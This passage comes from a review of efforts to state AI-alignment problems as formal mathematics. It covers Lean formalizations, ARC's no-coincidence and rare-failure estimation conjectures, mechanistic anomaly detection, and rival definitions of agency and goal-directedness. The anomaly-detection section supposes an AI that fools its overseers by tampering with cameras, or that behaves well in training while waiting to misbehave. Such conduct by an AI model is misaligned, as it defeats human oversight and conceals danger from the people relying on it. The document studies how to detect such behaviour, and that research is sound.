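SemantEq instead requires a chain of small steps from each statement to the other. A step may rearrange the logic, rewrite part of the statement using an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement in a simple way. The researchers then tested two methods of finding such chains.

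The first method is a search program that uses no AI. On 1,303 pairs of statements, it accepted none that differed in meaning and recognized 65.6% of those that matched. The best earlier tool of this kind, BEq+, recognized 61.8%, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted actually matched. On 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues assembled to test the audits, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq accepted none. In the second method, a language model writes the proofs and a program audits each step. With the best prompt, this method recognized 81.1% of 407 matching pairs and accepted none of 104 non-matching ones.

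This is good evidence that a machine can avoid false acceptances while recognizing most rewordings. A rejection is weaker evidence, since it only means that the method found no acceptable proof. The bigger limitation for alignment is that the method needs a trusted reference to compare with, and somebody writing the first formal definition of an aligned agent has none. Even when there is a reference, a candidate that copies a mistake in it still passes, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

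AI systems also seem weakest at definitions. Both *AIPROVER* and *SemantEq* cite an expert review of an AI formalization that found its proofs good but its choice of definitions poor. Min and colleagues found only one test set devoted to formalizing definitions, and it contains just 86. They add that people can disagree about whether two statements are the same even when both are formal. For example, someone who can work out that an integral equals 1/4 may regard "this integral is positive" and "1/4 is positive" as the same claim, while most readers would not.

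### A proof about utility, and what it says about alignment

The 2025 Lean proof of the expected-utility theorem comes with the most ambitious claims about alignment, so its code deserves a close look. The theorem, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. If the ranking obeys certain axioms, we can assign each outcome a utility so that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, had already formalized the theorem in Isabelle, another proof assistant, so the theorem itself is not in doubt. People do dispute what it implies about capable agents.

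The problem in the Lean version starts with the continuity axiom. The usual axiom says that if an agent strictly prefers lottery p to q, and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse. The Lean version assumes a strict preference only between p and r, so q can tie with either of them. The paper presents its wording as more precise than the classical one.

The axiom is far too strong, because q can now be p itself. Suppose p is worth 1 and r is worth 0. The axiom requires some gamble between them, with a nonzero chance of each, to be better than p, but every such gamble is worth less than 1. The same argument works whenever p is better than r, since another lemma in the paper proves that p is strictly better than any gamble between p and something worse. Only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries can therefore satisfy the axioms. The theorem is trivially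 true of these agents, with a utility of zero for every outcome.

A sanity-check lemma would have exposed this. The paper reports checking that preferences based on utility satisfy all the axioms, but the code it prints checks only independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change their order. An attempt to check continuity for an agent that prefers a dollar to nothing would have failed.

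Requiring strict preferences throughout repairs the axiom, although the proof would then have to treat ties separately. The paper's definition of an aligned AI also has problems. Its safety constraint requires that for every lottery with some chance of catastrophe, the AI ranks some lottery at least as high. Every AI satisfies this constraint, because every lottery ranks at least as high as itself.

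The code also reverses the other main condition, deference to human preferences. The condition applies when, for every lottery that humans rank p at least as high as, they also rank q at least as high. Humans therefore consider q at least as good as p, but the code requires the AI to rank p at least as high as q. The paper's explanation has p and q the other way round.

Because of these two mistakes, an AI whose only goal is catastrophe would meet the formal definition of an aligned one once someone repaired the continuity axiom. Suppose there are two outcomes, *fine* and *catastrophe*, and humans prefer whichever lottery has the lower chance of catastrophe. An AI that assigns a utility of 1 to *catastrophe* and 0 to *fine* prefers the higher chance. Whenever humans consider q at least as good as p, this AI ranks p at least as high as q, as the code requires. It also passes the safety constraint,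 as every AI does.

The paper makes several other claims that go beyond its printed code.

| Claim in the paper | What the printed code contains |
|---|---|
| A proof that learned reward models rank options consistently | An `axiom` that asserts it without proof |
| Conditions for an adequate set of training data | A check that the data set is not empty |
| Extraction of numerical utilities, such as 0.85 for Apple shares | A function that returns 0 for every outcome |
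| Verified bounds on regret, the loss from not acting optimally | No statement about regret |

Comments in the code do describe the second and third of these as simplified or placeholder versions. The unproved axiom is more serious because it is false. It applies to any reward model that fits a non-empty data set with no direct contradictions, and the code links a model's ranking to its utilities only by default, so an author can substitute any ranking. One such ranking puts one lottery above another and compares no other pairs. A model with this ranking fits a data set that contains only that comparison, so the axiom implies that the ranking is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of lotteries, even though it compares only one. Lean can prove any statement from a false axiom like this, though `#print axioms` would show that the proof depends on it.

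None of these problems depends on a flaw in Lean. A reader could find them all in the definitions and axioms without following any proofs, which supports Miranda's view that the statement, definitions and assumptions are what people need to understand. This reading takes care, though, because the paper's long explanation of each definition sounds reasonable.

### What alignment mathematics exists in Lean?

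There is little other work apart from that paper, but neighbouring fields have some useful material. Garg's library covers auctions, voting and fair division, and includes Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment. Garg also describes a separate library with the same name, in which human experts write the main definitions. Alignment theorists could build on either, though the second is safer for anyone who needs to trust the definitions.

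For alignment itself, the Manifund proposal mostly lists work to do. Its candidates include results by Vanessa Kosoy, by the agent-foundations researcher John Wentworth and by LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. It also names quantilizers and logical induction, two older ideas from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Quantilizers are agents that choose at random from the best few percent of their actions instead of always taking the best one. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Abram Demski, another agent-foundations researcher, has already run into mismatches between informal mathematics and its Lean version.

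The proposal's minimum budget is $7,000 for two months of work, including $3,000 a month for the mathematician and $200 for AI, a reasonable split if the statements are the part that needs a person. The proposal had attracted no bids. The proposer concedes that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody really has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system.

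## What does a well-stated alignment conjecture look like?

Theorists who can't define "safe" can start with a question that doesn't use the word. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does and use the explanation to predict when the network will misbehave. ARC has stated one idea behind this plan as an exact conjecture. A second is exact except for one word, and nobody has yet stated a third exactly.

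### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For instance, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a statement about circuits.

A circuit passes a string of bits through a series of gates, each of which acts on a few bits. In a reversible circuit, every gate can be undone, so the output determines the input. ARC considers reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. For such a circuit C, P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

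The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that reads a circuit and a string of advice about it and then accepts or rejects, such that:

1. V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.
2. Whenever P(C) is true, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept C.
3. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

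With n = 10 the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ inputs (about a million) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The probability that none do is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit that satisfies P probably has some structure that explains why. For example, a circuit that flips every bit satisfies P because it turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice could include this explanation. V needs such help because it can't try every input that ends in n zeros, of which there are 2²⁰⁰ when n = 100.

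Not every coincidence needs a reason. Jacob Hilton of ARC points out that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each should happen 1% of the time, about ten will happen by chance. The principle applies to coincidences that happen much more often than this.

Unlike a proof checker, V may accept some circuits for which P is false. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Then only 2ⁿ different cases matter, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making P false, so P holds for about 37% of such circuits. When P does hold, there may be no further reason for it, so V has to accept the circuit given only the advice that the first n bits don't change. But that advice is also true of similar circuits that fail P, so V will accept those too.

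### Getting the statement right

ARC's first attempt used ordinary circuits that output a single bit, and the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. This failed partly because many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so always getting 1 is no surprise. A verifier could also ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1.

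The next attempt used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and defined the coincidence as the output never being all zeros. A few test runs no longer help, because inputs that produce all zeros may exist but be too rare to find. But random circuits of this kind don't behave like random functions, so ARC switched to reversible circuits, which do, as far as anyone knows. ARC is willing to change the statement again if somebody finds a verifier that satisfies it by a trick.

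Allowing V to be wrong about 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker and easier to believe. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which a "no" has one. The question "Is P(C) true?" is in coNP, since one input that scores a hit proves that the answer is no, and it is as hard as any question in coNP. If V never accepted a circuit that fails P, its advice would be a certificate for "yes", and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

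ARC says that changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. Taken literally, that version is false, because a random circuit has a tiny chance of satisfying P, and V must then accept it. The third condition should cover only random circuits that fail P, and Hilton agreed with a reader that this wording is more natural. At 99%, this restriction makes almost no difference if P is as rare as ARC thinks.

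*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption about random circuits, the 1% error rate can be made arbitrarily small. The proof improves the verifier in rounds, each of which removes at least a fixed share of the remaining errors. If each round removed half, seven rounds would bring 1% below 0.01%. The error rate never reaches zero, so the result doesn't prove that NP = coNP.

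ARC's published argument that P(C) is hard to decide also contains a mistake. ARC takes any circuit C with n input bits and one output bit, and builds a reversible circuit C′ whose input is three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. C′ changes nothing if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. According to ARC's footnote, P(C′) is true exactly when C is satisfiable, meaning that some x gives C(x) = 1.

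The footnote reverses the condition. P(C′) is true only when C is *un*satisfiable, meaning that it outputs 0 on every x. The relevant inputs have z equal to all zeros, and if C(x) = 1 for some x, C′ leaves those zeros in place, which makes P(C′) false. The argument still works after this correction, because deciding that a circuit is unsatisfiable is one of the hardest problems in coNP, as ARC needed. But anyone who copied the footnote into Lean would have a false lemma. A counterexample is the circuit that always outputs 1, which is satisfiable, but C′ then changes nothing, so the all-zeros input makes P(C′) false.

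### A version for neural networks

Trained AI models are neural networks, so a conjecture about networks would be closer to what ARC cares about. A network alternates between multiplying by a table of weights and applying a simple function, the activation, to each number. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for random networks that behave like random functions. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that a deep network's outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs a constant subtracted to meet it.

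Their conjecture keeps the verifier and the advice but uses random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s produces an output whose n numbers are all negative.

The conjecture as printed appears to contradict itself. Each input has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so we should expect one such output. The probability of none is then about 37%, which is too high to count as a coincidence. If that estimate is right, V would have to accept about 37% of random networks while rejecting 99% of them. Asking about only half of the outputs would fix this. With n = 20, about a million inputs would each have a 1 in 1,024 chance, as in the circuit example. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. A prover could refute the printed version, but that wouldn't settle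 whether networks have explanations.

### What could a prover do with the circuit conjecture?

ARC thinks that its own conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, meaning that nobody can prove or disprove it from those axioms. A proof would have to rule out every circuit that satisfies P by luck and has no structure for the advice to describe. Such a circuit is extremely unlikely, but one could still exist for some of the infinitely many values of n. Lean's axioms are slightly stronger than ZFC, but the same reasoning applies to them, so an AI prover might search forever.

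A prover could still help with parts of the problem. Someone could propose a specific V and a limit on the length of its advice. A single circuit that satisfies P, but for which V accepts no advice within that limit, would refute the proposal. ARC thinks people could realistically find a V that probably works, even if they can never prove that it does. If the conjecture is false, a disproof might also exist, and Eric Neyman of ARC notes that it could show that every V misses some circuit without producing such a circuit.

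Either a proof or a disproof would need interpreting. If the conjecture is false, ARC would like to know, because it might then give up on explaining neural networks and change direction. But the conjecture could be true for an uninteresting reason, such as a verifier whose advice doesn't describe a circuit's structure, and ARC considers this more likely than an uninteresting disproof. The evidence so far is slight. Neyman reports that when ARC looked at small circuits built to satisfy P by a method a reader had suggested, it was obvious at a glance why they satisfied P.

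### Estimating rare failures

ARC hopes to use explanations to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, and then train the model to lower the estimate. The usual method is to run the model on many random inputs and count the failures, but this works poorly when failures are rare.

Suppose an output is catastrophic exactly when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. A catastrophe then happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, so it would take roughly that many samples to see one. Someone who understood this structure could instead measure each condition separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the three rates. This works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, catastrophes would be a trillion times more common than the estimate.

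ARC's matching sampling principle generalizes this idea. It says that for every network architecture there is an estimator, which receives the network's weights, an explanation about as long as the weights, and a target accuracy. The estimator must:

- take no longer than sampling would, up to a constant factor;
- have an average squared error no larger than sampling's;
- be mechanistic.

An earlier draft had a loophole. The estimator had to produce only one number, so the "explanation" could just be that number. In the current version, the estimator also receives a random context and has to be accurate on average over all contexts. There are far too many contexts for the explanation to list the answers.

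The first two requirements are mathematically precise, but the third uses the word "mechanistic", which has no exact definition. Without that requirement the principle would be trivially true, because sampling matches its own running time and accuracy. A prover given only the first two requirements would return an ordinary sampling program.

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), admits this in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The nearest thing ARC has to a definition is a rule that an estimator must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer illustrates the rule by asking for the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

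Suppose we check a thousand numbers, and 520 of them score +1 while the other 480 score −1. Sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes that the other billion numbers are like these. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the scores should balance out and that knowing one doesn't help predict another. The thousand scores then affect only their own share of the total, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero. The estimator may choose the thousand numbers at random, so a ban on randomness wouldn't capture what "mechanistic" means.

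Such an estimate can be badly wrong if its assumptions are wrong. ARC again answers with the no-coincidence principle. If the scores did not balance out, there would be a reason, and someone could give that reason to the estimator as advice.

### Random networks

ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a case of the principle for networks with random weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network of the kind described above, in which every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs from its weights, without running it on any of them.

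The method is called cumulant propagation, after the cumulants, which are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure spread and how quantities vary together. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and approximates how each layer changes them. For example, if a single ReLU receives a standard Gaussian input, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The algorithm returns the average at the last layer.

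Their first theorem shows that the basic algorithm matches sampling. For a network with n numbers in each layer, it achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². The second theorem gives a faster version that takes time of order n/ε², an improvement by a factor of n, provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². Both theorems assume that:

- the depth stays fixed while the width n grows;
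- the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers;
- the activations are polynomials, which ReLU is not;
- the error is an average over networks, so a particular one could do worse.

The comparison also assumes that both methods multiply matrices in the schoolbook way.

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with up to 256 numbers per layer, because a theorem about growing width doesn't establish whether the method beats sampling at any given width. They calculated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, the faster algorithms were about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but most of the current code's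 running time goes to steps that add little to that count.

The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. The researchers replaced the final activation with a threshold so that the output became a small probability. Sampling with N inputs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples need, the algorithm kept its error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than 1/5,695. Its output is still an estimate with no guarantee for the particular network, unlike the compact proofs that other researchers write about trained models.

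The theorems don't cover trained networks, which are the ones people worry about. The researchers did use their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

Analysing a trained network's finished weights may not be enough to explain it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it does. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, by recording each piece of structure as it appears. Winer concedes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of this step.

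### Good results for the wrong reasons

An estimate of how often a model causes catastrophes depends on a program that recognizes catastrophes, and a clever model might fool that program. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Sometimes it predicts that they will show the diamond because the diamond will still be there, and sometimes because somebody will have tampered with the cameras. People who see only the predicted images can't tell the two cases apart.

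Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed solution. Researchers would first explain why the cameras show the diamond in ordinary cases, where they trust that nobody has interfered. A detector would then raise an alarm whenever the cameras show the diamond for a different reason. If this worked, it could also catch a model that behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

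Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". The phrase "for a different reason" is hard to formalize because it requires defining when two explanations are the same, for inputs that may be unlike anything in the training data. *MAD Agenda* is one attempt to propose concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress, though its author was still defining the problems. ARC has mostly put the idea on hold.

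David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, gives an example of why the definition is hard. Suppose a thief sends nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI defends it with its own nanobots. Nothing like this happened in training, but the diamond really is safe. Matolcsi doubts that any definition would count this defense as the usual reason and camera tampering as an unusual one.

### The dispute over ARC's agenda

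Matolcsi's larger objection, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that some facts about a model can't be explained by looking only inside it. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of who won the 2008 US presidential election. Any account of the model has to accept this as a brute fact about its training data. But if researchers also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, they have explained nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be accepted without explanation.

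The search for explanations also needs a stopping point. A model might store the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity as the cause of both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, and run out before it reached the parts of the model where deception might be hidden. ARC recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

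In a 2026 reply in the comments on the same post, ARC changed the plan considerably. ARC now intends to explain everything that is pure computation and to treat only facts about the outside world as brute facts. For example, it should be possible to work out how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances against a given opponent without playing any games, and more accurately than by playing a batch of games and counting the wins. There is also no longer a need to choose what to explain during the search. One explanation, about as large as the model, would cover all the structure the model has learned, and the estimator would handle the remaining details by running longer.

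The reply says that ARC will separate brute facts from the rest by preferring simple facts about the data, such as "Obama follows Barack." A method that looks for simple facts would not adopt "This model always behaves nicely," because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

This answers part of the objection. It makes ARC's claim clearer and easier to test, since ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling something a brute fact. It also makes the claim much more ambitious, as acknowledged in the reply. The work of separating facts about the world from computation is still unfinished, and another ARC researcher agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic use in alignment requires it. The nanobot problem also remains, because even a complete explanation of a model doesn't determine which differences between explanations should raise an alarm.

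Paul Christiano became ARC's executive director in August 2026 and estimated the plan's chances in *Returning to ARC*. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

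Christiano considers these odds worth taking because there may be a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover only modestly, from 20% to perhaps 19.6%. ARC cannot yet fully explain even the very small networks in its AlgZoo collection. A complete explanation would still leave open what to align a model *to*, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the agenda.

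Christiano also wants AI to take over as much of ARC's technical work as possible, and is hiring someone to lead the effort. The estimation problems suit this well because anyone can measure an algorithm's error and running time, and researchers can tackle one architecture at a time. Winer already describes them as problems to parcel out to academics, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. There is no statement of the anomaly detection problem to hand over. Christiano warns that AI systems' conceptual research may still be "slop" when people most need it, which is a reason for people to work on the definitions now.

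## How do you choose among rival definitions of agency, goal-directedness and deception?

Some terms in alignment conjectures already have several definitions. For example, the statement "A fixed lookup table is never an agent" is true under one published definition of agency and false under another. A prover could settle either version, but the theorist would still have to choose which definition to use.

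Most of these definitions start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They differ in how they express this mathematically.

### Three definitions of an agent or a goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. An observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them using Bayes' rule:

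P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under all the agent descriptions together, each weighted by its prior plausibility. M_d is the same quantity for the device descriptions.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds favoured a device.

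*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will switch to choosing left.

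To apply this test to a whole system, they use a causal model, which represents which variables affect which. Each variable has a "mechanism" that determines how it depends on its causes. Experimenters change one mechanism at a time and see which others respond. They label D a decision, and U the utility it serves, if:

- D's mechanism responds to a change in U's mechanism even when U no longer affects anything else;
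- this response disappears when D no longer affects anything.

The first condition separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The mouse cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese, so it would ignore changes to the ice if its position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese. The second condition excludes variables that respond for no purpose. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the agents and their utilities under five assumptions, including that every agent maximizes its expected utility.

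MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, choose a utility function and consider every average utility that a policy could achieve. For each one, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent agents that pursue the utility with varying competence and are otherwise unpredictable. Then take the one that best predicts the system's real policy π and compare it with a prediction of pure chance. For one decision with n options, this gives

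MEG = max over q of E_π[ln q(action)] + ln n,

where q ranges over those most-random policies. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.

### A perfect score for a lookup table

Suppose a mouse has two options, can see where the cheese is, and goes towards it with probability p. A policy that goes towards the cheese with probability q assigns the mouse's choice an average log-probability of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q = p. MEG is therefore ln 2 − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the mouse's choice.

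MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it. They say that consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident, and that anyone who dislikes the result can give worse-than-random policies a negative score.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a different score that takes capability into account:

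GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average reward, R₀ is what random choice would earn, and R* is the most a system with the same capabilities could earn. The table compares the two scores for a mouse that can find the cheese every time.

| Chance of going to the cheese | MEG, in nats | GD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.368 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −1 |

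If the mouse's senses are right only 90% of the time and it always follows them, its MEG is still 0.368, but its GD rises from 0.8 to 1 because the mouse does as well as its senses allow.

A table with two lines, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right", could replace the mouse. Its p is 1, so it gets the maximum MEG of 0.693. If somebody then swapped the controls, so that "left" caused a move to the right, a mouse would learn to compensate. The table would keep giving the same outputs and never reach the cheese again, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

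The verdict changes if the system includes the process that built the table. A designer who knew about the swapped controls would have written the opposite table, so the designer and table together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues use the same argument for thermostats and for most policies trained by reinforcement learning (learning from reward). They count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy. A language model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed after training, but it may change its choice when the prompt explains that the controls are swapped, which looks like the kind of adaptation they have in mind for people.

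In *Agents and Devices*, the probability that a system is an agent depends on which device descriptions the observer considers. Suppose the cheese has been on each side ten times and the table has always gone to it. Using the formulas from the balloon experiment, a device model that estimates a separate habit for each line gives this behaviour a probability of (1/11)², or 1/121. An agent model only has to estimate how reliably the system pursues cheese, and gives 1/21. The probability that the table is an agent is therefore 121/142, or 85%. But if the observer uses the single device rule "go to the side with the cheese", the device model also gives 1/21, and the probability falls to 50%. Orseau and colleagues mention a similar tie for the thermostat, since "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

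### Getting the easy cases right

One reason to prefer a definition is that it classifies undisputed cases correctly. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, and Kenton and colleagues' definition gives this result because the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They think the approach in *Agents and Devices* could misclassify the rock, since it uses only the system's actual behaviour. MEG has the same weakness. If a modeller treats the rock's size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock scores ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is more than a perfect mouse does.

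The adaptation test gets other cases wrong. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer, and the two share one utility function. Sharing a utility function breaks one of the five assumptions, so the procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. That is a serious drawback for alignment, because a theorist can't ask whether the robot defers to the human if the model doesn't distinguish them.

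But the test has also exposed a mistake in a safety argument. Earlier work had proposed training a content recommender on clicks predicted by a model of each user, instead of on real clicks, so that the recommender would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, it reflects how people's opinions shift after they see recommendations, and the recommender will adapt to those shifts. The original diagram was the same whether or not the model was fit to past clicks, so it didn't show the difference.

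### Describing the same system differently

A definition should also give the same answer when we describe the same system differently. MEG does this for utility functions, since doubling every utility or adding a constant leaves its score unchanged. Simply plugging the utility into an older method would make the mouse look keener on cheese worth 2 than on cheese worth 1. MacDermott and colleagues criticize *Discovering Agents* because its procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller includes mechanism variables, although the models with and without them are essentially the same.

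MEG is less stable when we change the list of actions. If we split "move away from the cheese" into "walk away" and "run away", the perfect mouse's score rises from ln 2 to ln 3, or 1.099. The score of a mouse that goes to the cheese half the time, and otherwise walks or runs away equally often, rises from 0 to 0.059. The choice of target matters even more. If we let the utility depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since we can say that its goal was to do what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

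Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every definition of agency depends on four choices, which they call a reference frame: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use when asking what caused its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Their argument is philosophical, and they suggest a formal definition and proof as the next step.

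A conjecture can include the frame as a variable, but its author then has to choose a quantifier for it. Suppose a system counts as goal-directed if it has positive maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for *some* choice of target. Then every deterministic policy qualifies, because we can choose its own actions as the target. If the system must have positive MEG for *every* target, no system qualifies, because MEG is always zero for a target the system can't affect. A useful conjecture therefore has to specify which frames it covers, and someone has to justify that choice.

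Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Two of their weaker examples concern maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is zero when every policy earns the same utility, because the most random policy is then pure chance. They worry that a mouse in a maze without cheese, or one that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, would count as pursuing cheese or black holes, because random behaviour is as good as any other. They partly concede that MEG would be zero in these cases, but note that zero is then also the highest score available.

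Their objection about how narrowly to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues' own experiment shows the problem. They took the best policies for reaching a target region in a small grid and enlarged the region. As it grew from one square to three, MEG for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because a larger region is easier to reach by accident. But when they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest squares, so they seemed to be pursuing a narrower goal than the real one.

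### Can anyone apply these definitions to real models?

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, using a grid of 40 squares. Calculating MEG requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical for complicated systems. The adaptation test requires even more control, since researchers must change how each variable works and give the system a chance to detect the change.

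GD is easier to apply to language models. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested several models on separate skills, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements. They then simulated how well each model would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully. Most models did worse than their simulated results, partly because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in building a tower. Those models are now out of date, but the method still works for any task that researchers can divide into skills. Its weakness is that researchers have to estimate R*. If they underestimate a model's capabilities, a model that isn't using them fully can still look fully goal-directed.

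Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance. But when a maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. Someone who saw only these moves might conclude that collecting keys was one of the model's goals.

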